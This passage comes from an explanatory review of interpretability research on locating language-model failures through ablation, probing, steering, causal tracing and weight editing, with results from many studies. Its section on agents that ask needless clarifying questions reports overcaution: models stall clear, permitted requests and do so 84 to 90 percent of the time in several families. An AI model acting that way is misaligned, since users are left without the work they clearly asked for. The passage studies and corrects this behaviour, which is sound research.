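Removing layer 1 or layer 2 alone has no effect, even on the lead. Removing both raises the lead by 3 and ends the failure. A study that ablated one layer at a time would find only layer 3 and might report that the error begins there, although layer 3 only acts on the signal that the other two supply. To find layers 1 and 2, a study can use the factorial design that psychologists proposed for interacting mental processes, and measure the effect of removing layer 1 alone, layer 2 alone and both together. The number of tests grows quickly with this method. A 32-layer model has 496 pairs of layers and 4,960 sets of three, and testing individual heads would add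 many more combinations.

A backup may also start working only after the damage. Suppose layer 2 adds its 1 only when the signal is still zero. In the intact network, layer 2 now adds nothing, and layer 1 alone causes the error. But when a researcher removes layer 1, layer 2 adds its 1 and the network still answers Sydney. The researcher can show that the original error depended on layer 1 by removing it while holding layer 2 at its original output of zero. The signal then stays at zero and the network answers Canberra.

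Language models can also compensate for damage. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues reported that when they ablated one attention layer, a later layer often compensated, which they named the hydra effect after the monster that regrows its heads. In 2024, Rushing and Nanda found such self-repair in several families of models when they removed single attention heads. The repair was usually incomplete, but it varied a lot between prompts and sometimes overshot the original output. Part of it came from the rescaling models apply to the residual stream before the output. If removing a head makes the stream 10 percent shorter, rescaling enlarges everything that remains by about 11 percent, so the right answer can regain some of its score without any layer taking over the head's job.

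More recently, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treated the hydra effect as a case of overdetermination and argued that overdetermination mainly affects causal methods such as ablation, not probes.

A layer may have contributed to a failure even if removing it has no measured effect. The null result is more informative if the researcher has also removed the layer together with components likely to compensate for it, and has measured more than whether the answer is right. For example, if removing a layer moves Canberra's lead over Sydney from −3 to −1, the layer contributed substantially to the error, even though the model still answers Sydney.

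### Recovering a known lesion from its errors

Lesion studies usually work from known damage to its effects. Tracing a failure to its origin goes the other way, from errors to a location. In *Recovering Lesion Parameters from Aphasic Picture Naming Error Profiles*, Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works when the right answer is known.

They used LLaVA-Vicuna 1.6 13B, a model that takes both pictures and text and has 40 layers in its language part. In each run they damaged one layer by multiplying some of its weights by random factors:

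new weight = old weight × (1 + ε)

where ε is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. They varied the layer, the share of the layer's units affected (from 0 to 100 percent) and σ (from 1 to 2), for a total of 4,840 combinations. This is severe damage. Even at σ = 1, about 16 percent of the affected weights change sign.

Each damaged model named 175 line drawings from a test for people with aphasia, a loss of language that often follows a stroke. A classifier sorted the answers into seven kinds, including correct answers, words related in meaning, words related in sound, invented words and no response. A second neural network was then trained to infer the damage from a model's answers. The researchers trained ten versions of this network and tested each on 726 combinations left out of its training.

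| Recovered from the answers | Average result | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Share of units damaged | R² = 0.57 | 0 |
| Strength of the noise (σ) | R² = 0.32 | 0 |
| Exact layer | 14.8% | 2.5% |
| Within 5 layers | 77.6% | 27.5% |
| Within 10 layers | 88.4% | 52.5% |

R² is the share of the variation that the predictions explain. The network could usually identify a layer close to the damaged one, but seldom the exact layer. The exact-layer score slightly understates its accuracy, because 440 of the 4,840 combinations had no units damaged, and no method could tell which layer those combinations nominally targeted. Leaving them out would raise the score only to about 16 percent.

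The kinds of error that clinicians count reflected how badly the model was damaged, but most of the information about where came from other measurements. The network received 166 measurements, including answer length, the model's confidence in each word, and how close the answers were in meaning to the right ones. With only the seven error rates, it found the exact layer 4.9 percent of the time and came within five layers 35 percent of the time. It still estimated the share of units damaged almost as well as with the full set, with an R² of 0.55.

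Damage was also easier to locate in the first and last layers than in the middle ones. The network identified the exact layer 36 percent of the time when the damage was in the first three layers, 10 percent when it was in layers 3 to 18 (counting from 0), and 20 percent when it was in the last four.

Yang and colleagues then applied the recovered damage to a fresh copy of the model to see whether it would make the same mix of errors. The mix was close in 81.4 percent of cases, and about as often when the network had identified the wrong layer as when it had identified the right one. In a repeat with new random noise, the figure was 79.9 percent. Choosing the layer at random lowered it to 62.8 percent, and replacing the estimated strength with the average lowered it to 42.4 percent, so the strength of the damage mattered more than its location.

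This test was a weak check on location because it compared only the seven error rates, the measurements that are least informative about the layer. Two damaged models could match on all seven and still give quite different answers to individual pictures.

The researchers suggest that many layers are functionally redundant, while accepting that their network may have lacked the right measurements. If the layers were backups for each other, damaging one should do little harm. But the study found that damage of similar strength in different layers often causes similar harm. This fits better with "redundant" meaning that damage to any of the layers does similar harm. Layers can be redundant in that sense and still all be necessary, just as every link in a chain is necessary even though cutting any of them has the same result.

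The researchers also gave the network the test results of 278 stroke survivors. Its estimates of the share of units damaged differed between types of aphasia, as did its estimates of the damaged layer, though less strongly. Only 12 of the 166 measurements exist for patients, and with those 12 the network could barely locate damage in the model it was trained on. The patient data included no brain scans, and the researchers don't claim that a layer corresponds to a brain region.

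Yang and colleagues damaged only one model, and they present the result as proof that such recovery is possible, not as a finding about language models in general. Recovery might be easier or harder in a model with a different depth or training. They also damaged attention and the MLP together in every run. Damage to just one head or one MLP might leave a more recognisable pattern of errors.

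## Where a failure can be read and where it can be changed

When a probe detects a failure best at layer 18, it shows only that some information is present in that layer's activations, so intervening there may not change the failure. The information may be left over from a step that has already finished, or it may merely accompany the failure, as the topic of a hard question does. It is also possible that no later layer uses it. The classifiers that identified people's tasks from brain scans had the same limit.

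In the toy network that answered Sydney, the failure can still be read after the point where it can be corrected. A probe can use the cue to tell the failing run from the succeeding one equally well after layers 2 and 3, because nothing erases the cue. Raising the cue after layer 2 corrects the answer, but raising it after layer 3 has no effect because no later layer reads it.

A failure can also be corrected at a point where it can't be read. The two runs are identical after layer 1, so no probe there could predict which one will fail. But raising Canberra's lead by 2 at that point corrects the failing run, which then ends with Canberra ahead by 0.5.

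### Erasing what a probe reads

To find out whether a model uses a piece of information, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, erased it and watched what happened. They worked with BERT, which predicts words from their context. To erase a property such as part of speech, they trained a linear probe to predict it and removed the directions the probe relied on. If w is one such direction, with length 1, the activations x become

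x − (w · x) w

and nothing is left along w. They then trained a new probe on what remained, removed its directions too, and continued until a new probe could do almost no better than always guessing the commonest label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94 percent of words correctly. (The words were visible in the input, which makes this much easier than filling in a gap.)

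| Property erased | Probe accuracy before | Guessing the commonest label | Directions removed | Words right after erasing | Words right after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Part of speech | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

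A probe could easily read where phrases start, but BERT did no worse when that information was removed. Part of speech clearly mattered. The last row is the least informative, despite showing the most dramatic result, because it involved removing 738 of BERT's 768 directions, and removing that many at random did almost as much harm. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much the property mattered, though six is too few to establish much.

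These figures come from BERT's final layer, but Elazar and colleagues also erased properties at each earlier layer. When BERT had to fill in a missing word, erasing part of speech harmed its predictions most around layer 3 and at layer 12, but probes could read part of speech accurately only in the last few layers. A researcher who chose a layer by probe accuracy would have missed layer 3.

A small effect from erasing information in an early layer doesn't show that the information was unimportant. Erasure removes only what a linear probe can find, and later layers can rebuild what was removed. When the word was visible and the researchers erased its part of speech in one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only about 6 to 13 points of accuracy.

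### Readable directions that change nothing

Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, tracked the gap between reading a failure and changing it over the course of training. The study tested six sizes of the Pythia language models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight training checkpoints each, on four kinds of simple task. From the 1,000th training step onwards, probes reached an AUC of at least 0.990 at every size. The models' output scores took much longer to reflect the answer. In the largest model, their AUC started at 0.524 and passed 0.9 only at the last checkpoint.

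Xun then pushed the residual stream along the probe's direction, at the layer where the probe read it, and compared the effect with that of same-sized pushes in random directions. In 43 of the 48 combinations of size and checkpoint, the effects were indistinguishable. Pushing along the probe's direction made the answers worse in four combinations, all within the first 2,000 steps, and better in only one. With the cut-off Xun used, about two of the 48 results should stand out by chance.

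Xun concludes that representations become readable before they become causal, meaning earlier in training, not in earlier layers. The data support the claim about readability better than the claim about causality. At the final checkpoint, the direction still had no significant effect in any of the six models, so the study never observed it becoming causal. The near-perfect probe scores at step 1,000 may also be due largely to the words of the prompt, since probes can recover a good deal of information from untrained networks. A repeat with two sizes of another model, OLMo-2, gave similar results, but Xun considers it weak support.

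One reason for such null results is that a probe's direction can mix information the model uses with information it doesn't use. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to split a truthfulness probe for Gemma-2-9B into features. Ablating features that both the probe and the model relied on changed up to 27 percent of outputs, compared with 6 percent for the same number of features that only the probe relied on and 1 percent for random features.

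Later layers may also undo the effect of steering. *Stories in Space* (2026) steered a model at layer 9, chosen because probes worked close to their best there. The change was detectable at that layer but faded within a few more, and the model's behaviour stayed the same. When the paper steered a whole range of layers, the effect lasted to the output. As with ablation, a null result at one layer doesn't rule out that the model uses the information.

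Steering along a direction may not help even when the model uses that direction. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a study of medical questions, erasing the direction that revealed failures lowered the model's accuracy by 3.6 percentage points. The model apparently used the direction, but steering along it didn't correct the failures.

### Changeable but hard to read

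Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, found mismatches both ways. They studied models trained on both images and text, but tested them on text alone. For each model, they computed the average difference between activations on text and on images, then removed that direction from the activations as the model ran. They compared how much this hurt performance on spatial tasks, such as following directions on a grid, with how much it hurt performance on logic tasks.

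In Chameleon-7B, reading and changing were both possible at layer 5. The direction alone was enough to distinguish the grid task from a logic task every time, and removing it lowered grid accuracy by 27.6 points while raising logic accuracy by 5.6. But the same readout averaged 94 to 98 percent accuracy across the first 16 layers, so a probe would not have singled out layer 5.

BAGEL, which has separate pathways for understanding and generating images, showed the first kind of mismatch. In the understanding pathway, the direction separated the two tasks with 73 percent accuracy, well above random directions, but removing it did not harm spatial tasks more than others.

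Qwen3-VL-8B gave the opposite result. Removing its direction at layer 8 lowered accuracy on questions about coloured objects by 75.7 points and left a logic task unharmed. But that direction distinguished the grid task from a logic task with only 54 percent accuracy, while random directions averaged 82.5 percent. The comparison is loose because the probe and the intervention concerned different tasks, and removing the direction hardly affected the grid task in this model. The direction could identify the task poorly and still carry readable information about coloured objects.

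Zhang and colleagues also describe a model, Emu3, that seemed to have the information it needed and still failed. A probe predicted with 90 percent accuracy whether a route ended ahead of or behind its starting point (always guessing the more common answer would score 67 percent), yet Emu3 answered only 12 to 18 percent of the grid questions correctly. They infer that the bottleneck is in how the model uses what it represents. That may be right, but these are yes-or-no questions about whether the route returns to its start, and a score that far below half suggests Emu3 had trouble giving an answer at all. The probe also worked best on the starting vectors, before any layer had run, so its success doesn't show that Emu3 had worked out the position.

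### Agents that ask needless questions

A more complete design follows one failure from probing through intervention to retraining. Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, studied AI agents that ask for clarification when a request is already clear. For example, a user might ask the agent to send the draft addressed to Sam, in a workspace containing three items. If only one draft is addressed to Sam, the agent should send it. Each scenario was paired with another that had the same instruction but a different workspace, which made the request ambiguous.

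The method compares cases where a model asks needlessly with cases where it acts, so it needs a model that does both. Only 5 of 13 model families qualified. Of the other eight, three asked about every clear request, two almost never asked even when they should have, and three didn't follow the reply format. Four of the qualifying families asked needlessly about 84 to 90 percent of the time, and the fifth, Phi-4, about 36 percent.

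At the last token of the prompt, probes predicted almost perfectly whether the model would ask, with a best AUC of 0.997 or higher in every family. The researchers gave this little weight because in Qwen, a classifier that used only features of the prompt, not the model's activations, reached 0.93 to 0.99.

They then intervened on the probe's direction. If d is that direction, with length 1, they changed the activations x to

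x′ = x + (t − d · x) d

which sets the component along d to a target t and leaves everything else alone. They tried two targets. The smaller push set t to the average for runs in which the model acted. The larger push went past that average by the whole distance between the two groups. For example, if needless questions averaged −3 along d and actions averaged 1, the targets would be 1 and 5.

To avoid selection bias, they used training examples to choose the layer and the size of the push, then ran the test examples once. The table gives the share of needless questions that became actions.

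| Model | Layer chosen (depth) | Larger push | Smaller push | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28 of 36 (78%) | 97% | 20% | 0 of 74 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 21 of 26 (81%) | 83% | 12% | 0 of 76 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 21 of 32 (66%) | 72% | 20% | 0 of 79 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 22 of 40 (55%) | 95% | 16% | 0 of 81 |
| Phi-4 | 22 of 40 (55%) | 100% | 75% | 0 of 24 |

Random directions flipped at most 1 of 74 cases at any layer tested. The push also didn't simply break the models, since Qwen acted on the correct item 95 percent of the time when it wrote out its full reply.

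The random control is weaker than it looks, as Zavattari and colleagues acknowledge. They ran it only with the recipe for the smaller push, which hardly moves the activations along a random direction because the two groups have almost the same average there. The control shows that the procedure itself doesn't flip decisions, but not what an equally large push in some other direction would do. The fairer comparison is between the last two columns, where the effect is 12 to 20 percent against zero in four families and much larger in Phi-4.

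In another control, the researchers told the models either always or never to ask questions, and took the difference in activations as a "style" direction. With the smaller push in Gemma, this direction flipped all 76 needless questions, while the probe's direction flipped 9. In Qwen, the probe's direction flipped 15 of 74 and the style direction flipped 5. So the best direction for reading a decision isn't always the best one for changing it, even at the same layer.

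The depths also differed. In Qwen, probes could predict the decision well before layer 28, but intervening at layers 12 and 20 flipped no decisions, and intervening at layer 24 flipped 23 percent. In Phi-4, intervening at any tested layer from 22 to 34 flipped the decision on all 24 questions, so these results don't identify a single layer as the site.

### A correct belief with no effect

To test whether models ask needless questions because they represent the request as ambiguous, the researchers trained a second probe to tell clear requests from ambiguous ones. In four families, this probe classed requests as clear even when the model went on to ask about them, with scores nearly as strong as when the model acted. In Qwen, the average score was −2.22 when the model asked and −2.65 when it acted, where negative means clear.

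Changing this apparent belief had almost no effect. Pushing it further towards "clear" removed at most 1 of 74 needless questions in Qwen and none of 76 in Gemma. Pushing it towards "ambiguous" on requests where the model had acted produced no questions in 13 attempts in Qwen and one in 12 in Gemma. These last two samples are small, so the true rates could be as high as 23 and 35 percent. The researchers ran this causal test in only two of the four model families, so for OLMo-3 and Mistral-Nemo the evidence that the belief doesn't affect behavior is only correlational.

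They conclude that these models detect that the request is clear and ask anyway. The experiment does show that better detection of ambiguity is unlikely to help, since detection already works. But the decision to ask might use the same information from elsewhere, such as the list of items, and not the copy at the last token. In Phi-4, by contrast, needless questions came with scores much closer to the boundary, so they may reflect real uncertainty.

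### Retraining the layers that mattered

Zavattari and colleagues tested whether retraining the layers where a decision can be switched is the best way to correct it permanently. They compared two versions of LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights. One version trained only the layers around the causal site and the other trained all layers, on the same corrected examples. A retrained model passed if it needed at most half as many interventions and at most half as much total effort from a simulated supervisor, while keeping nearly all its legitimate questions and its general ability.

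| Model | Passes, causal layers only | Passes, all layers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Training only the causal layers worked reliably only in Qwen. Gemma stopped asking questions altogether, even on all 100 ambiguous requests. Widening the trained band showed that Gemma could learn to ask less with 8 to 12 layers, but needed 18 of its 26 layers to also learn when a question was warranted. Qwen learned both with 8 of its 36 layers.

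The researchers tried to predict which models would suit the narrow method. The decision and style directions were nearly perpendicular in Qwen and overlapped in Gemma, so they wrote a rule that low overlap would mean success. OLMo-3 had the lowest overlap and failed. They then added a second rule based on the depth of the causal site. For Phi-4, the original rule predicted a full pass, and the new one predicted that the model would lose too many legitimate questions. Both were wrong, because Phi-4 kept those questions but its workload fell by only 28 percent, short of the 50 percent standard. The researchers stopped there, as they had agreed in advance not to keep adjusting the rule to fit the same five models.

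### An irrelevant number and one attention head

The second case traces a failure to something much smaller than a layer. In *Confidence Without Cause*, Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) wrote physics problems containing a detail that can't affect the answer, such as the floor area of the laboratory in a question about a moving object's energy. Each problem came in four versions that differed only in that detail, and algebra software checked that the answer stayed the same.

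They measured how far the irrelevant detail lowered a model's confidence in the correct answer:

S = largest drop in log-probability from the first version to any other

An ideal solver would have S = 0. Qwen2.5-7B answered all four versions of the floor-area problem correctly, but S was 1.03, so the probability of the right answer fell to about 36 percent of its original value. S was 0.5 or more on 70 of 140 problems. The effects were largest when the irrelevant number was close to the answer. For example, one problem mentioned an unrelated 6.9 when the answer was 6.928.

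A probe predicted which problems would be sensitive, with its best AUC of 0.760 at layer 18 of 28. A much simpler predictor, based on the model's uncertainty about its next word, reached 0.727, and the sample was too small to determine whether the probe was better.

To find a cause, the researchers removed attention heads on 20 strongly sensitive problems and calculated

recovery = (S before − S after) / S before.

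A recovery of 1 means the drop in confidence is gone. Most of the effect came from head 11 in layer 16.

| Intervention | Average recovery |
|---|---|
| Remove heads 11, 13, 24 and 26 in layer 16 | 1.870 |
| Remove head 11 in layer 16 | 1.848 |
| Remove head 11 in layer 15 | 0.540 |
| Remove head 11 in layer 17 | −0.049 |
| Remove the four heads at another layer (layer 10) | 0.374 |
| Random changes of equal size in layer 16 | 0.021 |
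| Insert activations from an unrelated problem | −0.037 |
| Insert activations from a problem with the same answer | 0.405 |
| Insert activations from a problem whose irrelevant detail did no harm | 0.590 |

Accuracy on 40 other problems rose only from 70.0 to 71.3 percent, so removing the heads didn't generally damage the model. The random changes were as large as the real one, which makes them a stricter control than the random directions in the needless-question study. But several less specific interventions recovered 0.4 to 0.6, so part of the effect doesn't depend on this head. Mishra and colleagues attribute 68 percent of it specifically to sensitivity.

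A recovery above 1 isn't better than a recovery of 1. If S starts at 2 and the recovery is 1.85, S ends at −1.7. When the irrelevant number changes, the model's confidence in the right answer then rises by at least 1.7 units of log-probability. The model still responds to a number it should ignore, almost as strongly as before but in the opposite direction. The researchers also report an average of 0.969 with each problem's recovery capped at 1, but this treats every reversal as a perfect repair. Comparing the average distance of S from zero before and after would show how much of the sensitivity went away.

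The sharp drop in the neighbouring layers is also less informative than it seems. Head numbers are arbitrary, so heads with the same number in different layers have no special connection. The low score in layer 17 shows that head 11 in that layer doesn't matter, but another head there might. The evidence that a particular head matters is therefore stronger than the evidence that a particular layer does.

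The researchers seem to have chosen the heads using the same 20 problems, so their results on ten other problems are better evidence. Removing the four heads worked on all five problems that included an irrelevant quantity, but on only one of the five that restated a quantity in different units. The same method had no reliable effect in Llama-3.1-8B or a larger DeepSeek model.

Here too, the direction used to read the failure was a poor means of changing it. Adding the layer-16 probe's direction at twice the probe's normal scale made 37 percent of previously stable problems sensitive. Replacing the entire residual stream at the last prompt token, where the probe reads, recovered only 0.108.

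### Before the point of control

Both studies found a place where a decision can still be changed, which no layer statistic can establish. Their results don't show where the decision was first formed, because a late patch can correct an early error. The extreme case in the toy network is adding 2 to Canberra's lead after layer 3, when the lead is already the answer.

The causal site in Gemma may be close to that situation. Zavattari and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to examine layer 21, and the few features that could flip a decision included some associated with the words that open the two kinds of reply. Features that seemed to detect choices or unclear requests flipped no decisions. An automatic tool labelled the features, and even the most effective set flipped the decision on only 7 of 78 questions. Layer 21 may therefore be where the model prepares its first word, perhaps long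 after something else led it towards asking.

They also intervened only at the last token of the prompt. Interventions there at Qwen's layers 12 and 20 flipped no outputs, but at that depth the relevant information may still be at other tokens, such as the list of items. A decision can also be spread over many tokens. In an exploratory experiment for *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), researchers swapped a model's entire state at layer 20 partway through its written reasoning. This often changed which candidate answer the model mentioned next, but the final answer changed in only 0.5 percent of cases, compared with 0.3 percent without a swap.

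Head 11 in the physics study, like any attention head, moves information that earlier layers have prepared. An earlier layer may already have marked the irrelevant number as a likely answer, and the head may only pass it on. The four versions of each problem differ only in that number, so they can be used to test this. Replacing the residual stream at all of the number's tokens before the first layer with values from the first version would turn the prompt into that version and give a recovery of exactly 1. Mishra and colleagues got a recovery of only 0.032 when they replaced the stream at the irrelevant detail. If they used the first version as the source and covered the whole number, its influence must already have moved to other tokens by the layer they patched. Repeating the replacement at every layer would show when that happens.

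## Whether fixing a model at a layer shows the failure began there

Suppose a researcher edits layer 15 and a model stops giving a certain wrong answer. This does not by itself show that the failure began in layer 15, but many papers reason as if it did. They pick a location with a probe or with patching, change the model there, and treat the new behaviour as confirmation of the location.

Parkinson's disease is a clear counterexample. It kills dopamine-producing cells in the substantia nigra, a small region of the midbrain. Surgeons can relieve the tremor and stiffness by placing an electrode that stimulates another structure, the subthalamic nucleus, but nobody thinks the disease began there. Stimulation helps because the two regions belong to the same circuit.

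The argument has the same form as reverse inference, and Bayes' theorem again shows how much it is worth. A successful edit at layer L multiplies the odds that the failure began at L by

P(edit at L works | failure began at L) / P(edit at L works | failure began elsewhere).

If editing layer L fixes a failure about as often wherever the failure began, a successful fix is almost no evidence that it began at L. To find out whether this is the case, researchers have to edit models in places where the behaviour isn't thought to be located.

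### Editing a fact at the wrong layer

Hase and colleagues did this in 2023 with the 652 facts they had traced in GPT-J. For each fact, they compared the causal tracing effect at a layer with the success of an edit at the same layer. Their main editing method was ROME, which Meng and colleagues had introduced alongside causal tracing. ROME treats one weight matrix in an MLP as a memory. The activation at the last token of a subject's name serves as a key, k, and the matrix W turns it into a value, v, that carries information about the subject:

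Wk = v

To change a fact, ROME searches for a value v* that makes the model give a new answer, then alters W so that the same key produces v*. In one example, the edited model completes "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in" with "Sweden".

Hase and colleagues edited each fact at nine different layers, one at a time. They scored an edit by how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability it achieved:

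score = [P(new answer after edit) − P(new answer before)] / [1 − P(new answer before)]

If facts are easiest to change where the model stores them, edits should score higher where tracing effects are stronger. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation was −0.13, so facts with stronger tracing effects were very slightly harder to edit. At most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7 percent of the variation in scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 percent.

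The contrast between those percentages is less striking than it looks. Edits scored above 96 percent on average at every tested layer except the last, so most of the variation was probably between the last layer and the other eight. That left little for tracing to explain. But the high scores are also the strongest evidence against the argument from editing. If we treat 96 percent as a success rate, the ratio above can't exceed 1/0.96, or about 1.04.

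Hase and colleagues also looked for a connection between tracing and editing by making the editing task more like tracing. In some versions they erased or strengthened the true fact. In another, they trained the model to give the true answer even when noise obscured the subject's name, as it does in tracing. Across all the tasks and four editing methods, the choice of layer explained 58.5 percent of the variation in editing success on average. Tracing results could have explained much of the rest, but they added at most 3.2 percentage points.

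They concluded that tracing shows where a running model carries information about a fact, while editing shows where changing the weights alters the answer. The tracing results could therefore be correct and still give no guidance on where to edit, and a successful edit would not confirm them. They suggested that edits work in so many places because a change at one layer can override what five or ten other layers contribute. They found this surprising because later layers depend on receiving the right input from earlier ones.

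A fact may also have no single location to edit. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the fact of where the Eiffel Tower is to layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on the wording of the prompt. For the Space Needle, two wordings gave layers 14 and 18. These are only two facts, but they show that the traced layer can depend on the prompt's wording as well as on the fact.

### When tracing and editing agree

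Tracing and editing sometimes favour the same layers. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) studied models that start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps, using the text on both sides. They tried an edit in successive four-layer windows and ranked the windows by editing success and by tracing effect. The rank correlation was 0.98 for the LLaDA model but only 0.33 for Dream. In Dream, tracing effects declined after the early and middle layers, while edits kept working in much deeper layers.

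Poor tracing doesn't seem to explain the disagreement. In both models, tracing results had correlations of 0.90 to 0.98 with those of two other localization methods, one based on gradients and one on removing MLP outputs. Park and Jo therefore chose their editing layers by testing edits directly.

The 0.98 doesn't contradict the near-zero correlations in GPT-J, because Park and Jo compared average curves across layers, while Hase and colleagues mainly compared individual facts at the same layer. Average tracing and editing curves can rise and fall together even if the facts with the strongest tracing effects are no easier to edit. The four-layer windows also overlap, so they provide fewer independent comparisons than there are windows.

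### Random heads that work just as well

Hase and colleagues changed facts, which a model might well store in many places. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested a broader behaviour, truthfulness, in a case where the evidence for a location looked strong. They began by repeating an earlier method on Alpaca-7B, a model with 1,024 attention heads:

1. Run the model on true and false answers to TruthfulQA questions.
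2. Train a probe on each head to tell the two kinds of answer apart, and keep the 16 heads with the most accurate probes.
3. For each of these heads, find the difference between its average activations on true and false answers.
4. While the model writes, add a scaled version of that difference to the head's output.

The intervention made the model's answers more truthful while keeping them informative. As a control, Wang and Veitch applied it to 16 randomly chosen heads, and repeated this with 16 different random sets. Intervening on the heads chosen by probes worked much better (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and intervening on random heads often had no noticeable effect. Most readers would accept this as evidence that truthfulness is localized in the chosen heads.

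But the control edits to random heads may have failed because the edits themselves were poor. The probes and the intervention both relied on the difference between activations on true and false answers. Where a probe works badly, the estimated difference may be mostly noise, so adding it will do little.

Wang and Veitch therefore looked for the best edit at each location. Write o for the combined outputs of all the heads in a layer. Their edit changes this to

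o′ = o + (a · o) b

where training chooses a and b to make true answers more likely relative to false ones. The vector b is zero for every head outside the chosen set. At the heads chosen by probes, the trained edit worked about as well as training all the heads. At the same random heads that had failed before, it often worked just as well.

Training sixteen heads might have worked because it gave training a lot of freedom, so they also tried 24 randomly sampled heads one at a time. Training any one of five of these worked as well as training all the heads, and none of the five had high probe accuracy. If the sample is representative, about 200 of the model's 1,024 heads would work as well, although with only 24 tested the number could be anywhere from roughly 70 to 430. When so many heads would work, an edit's success at one of them gives little reason to single that head out.

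### Is the best edit elsewhere a fair comparison?

Claiming that a failure began at one layer implies that this layer differs from the others, so a fair test also has to look for edits that work at the other layers. In the toy network that answered Sydney, the simple method would add to each layer the difference between its contributions in the succeeding and failing runs. Layer 1 contributes the same amount in both, so the method adds nothing there. But a trained edit at layer 1 could add 2 to Canberra's lead, which is enough to correct the answer, and the same edit would work at layers 2 and 3. An experimenter who used only the simple method would wrongly conclude that editing layer 1 can't correct the failure.

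This example also shows a problem with the comparison. Layer 1 never adds 2 to Canberra's lead by itself, so the trained edit installs a new behaviour there. Training may have done the same at Alpaca's random heads. Another problem is that Wang and Veitch restricted only b to the chosen heads. The strength of the edit, a · o, can depend on every head in the layer, so an edit at one random head could still use information from the other heads.

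These are good reasons not to conclude that truthfulness has no location in Alpaca. But the argument from editing still fails, because the heads chosen by probes were trained in the same way. If training can install truthfulness at random heads, it may have done so at the chosen heads too.

The simple intervention can still provide some evidence. It adds a difference that the model already produces, so it is less likely to install something new, and it worked far better at the chosen heads. With trained edits, those heads still had a slight advantage on multiple-choice scores, which measure the probability a model gives to fixed answers. Wang and Veitch suggest that the heads may be special for what the model "knows" rather than what it writes, but caution that this is not rigorous evidence.

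A flexible edit can succeed at a location that doesn't matter, but limiting the edit tightly can make it fail at one that does. Researchers could help readers judge the results by reporting both kinds of edit, each with the same limits at every location. One way to limit an edit is activation patching from a real run, which uses only values the model has produced.

Comparing edits at different locations can also clearly favour one location. *Distilling Instructions into Weights* (2026) studied a robot controller that let go of objects too early, and built the same correction into several parts of its network. Editing the part that interprets images and instructions raised successful trials from 5 to 55 out of 64. Every other placement did worse, and only this one carried over to new tasks. This is stronger evidence for that location than a single successful edit would be. However, the edits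 used different formulas in different parts, so a better edit elsewhere might have narrowed the gap.

### Failed edits

A failed edit doesn't show that a location is wrong, either. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) studied math solutions in which a model writes one wrong plus or minus sign but gets the rest of the arithmetic right. At each layer, they applied the model's output step to the residual stream and measured how much higher the written sign scored than the other sign. In five models, this gap usually peaked in the last quarter of the network.

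They then subtracted a "sign direction" from the residual stream. In Llama-3.3-70B this changed 13 of 14 wrong minus signs in calculus problems to plus, while random directions and edits at control layers had no effect. In Phi-4 the measurements pointed just as clearly to the late layers, yet the same intervention changed almost nothing. About 15 layers in Phi-4 contribute to choosing the sign, and the chosen sign leads by a much larger margin. An experimenter who used editing to test location would have concluded that the failure was in the late layers of Llama but not of Phi-4.

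Even in Llama, the repair doesn't show that the mistake began late. Models mostly settled on correct signs in the late layers too, so these layers seem to produce signs in general. Subtracting the direction also pushes the model away from minus whether or not minus is right, since it turned correct minus signs into wrong signs but left all 72 correct plus signs unchanged.

Agarwal and colleagues argue that an error inherited from earlier layers would have been visible in the middle of the network, where they saw none. But their measurement detects only information that already favours one output sign over the other. In the toy network, the misspelling weakened the cue at layer 2 without changing Canberra's lead. A model could similarly lose information about its place in a calculation long before the scores for plus and minus change.

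Qwen-2.5-72B resembles the toy network in another way. Two of its late layers push towards minus regardless of the right answer, and a layer between them opposes this most strongly when the model writes plus. The model errs when nothing opposes the push towards minus. Either weakening that push or strengthening the opposition to it would presumably correct such an error, so the success of either repair couldn't show which layer caused it.

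Edits can also fail because of how researchers construct them. When Park and Jo changed facts in LLaDA, 92 percent of edits succeeded if the new answer was one token long, but only 27 percent if it was four. They had trained the edits only on blank answers, but the model also works from partly filled answers as it writes. When they included those in the training, success on four-token answers rose to 73 percent with the same layers edited. Some of that gain came from longer training, which alone raised success to 39 percent.

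Nobody knows for certain where a real model stores what it has learned, which is a difficulty for all these studies. As *LACUNA* (2026) points out, checking one localization method against another shows only whether they agree. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting knowledge at a known location. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) did so in a study of unlearning, or making a model forget something. It identified the planted location accurately, but knowing the location didn't predict which intervention would work better. Even a correct location, then, may not show how best to repair a model.

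This fits the study of needless questions, where retraining only the causal layers worked reliably in one of five model families. Zavattari and colleagues had first considered a different failure, in which agents repeated questions the user had already answered. It disappeared when the prompt showed the agent its own earlier question, so no layer needed repair. But one of their later attempts at retraining changed the weights in a way that brought the behaviour back, so the same symptom can come from either the prompt or the weights.

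### Weakening "hallucination layers"

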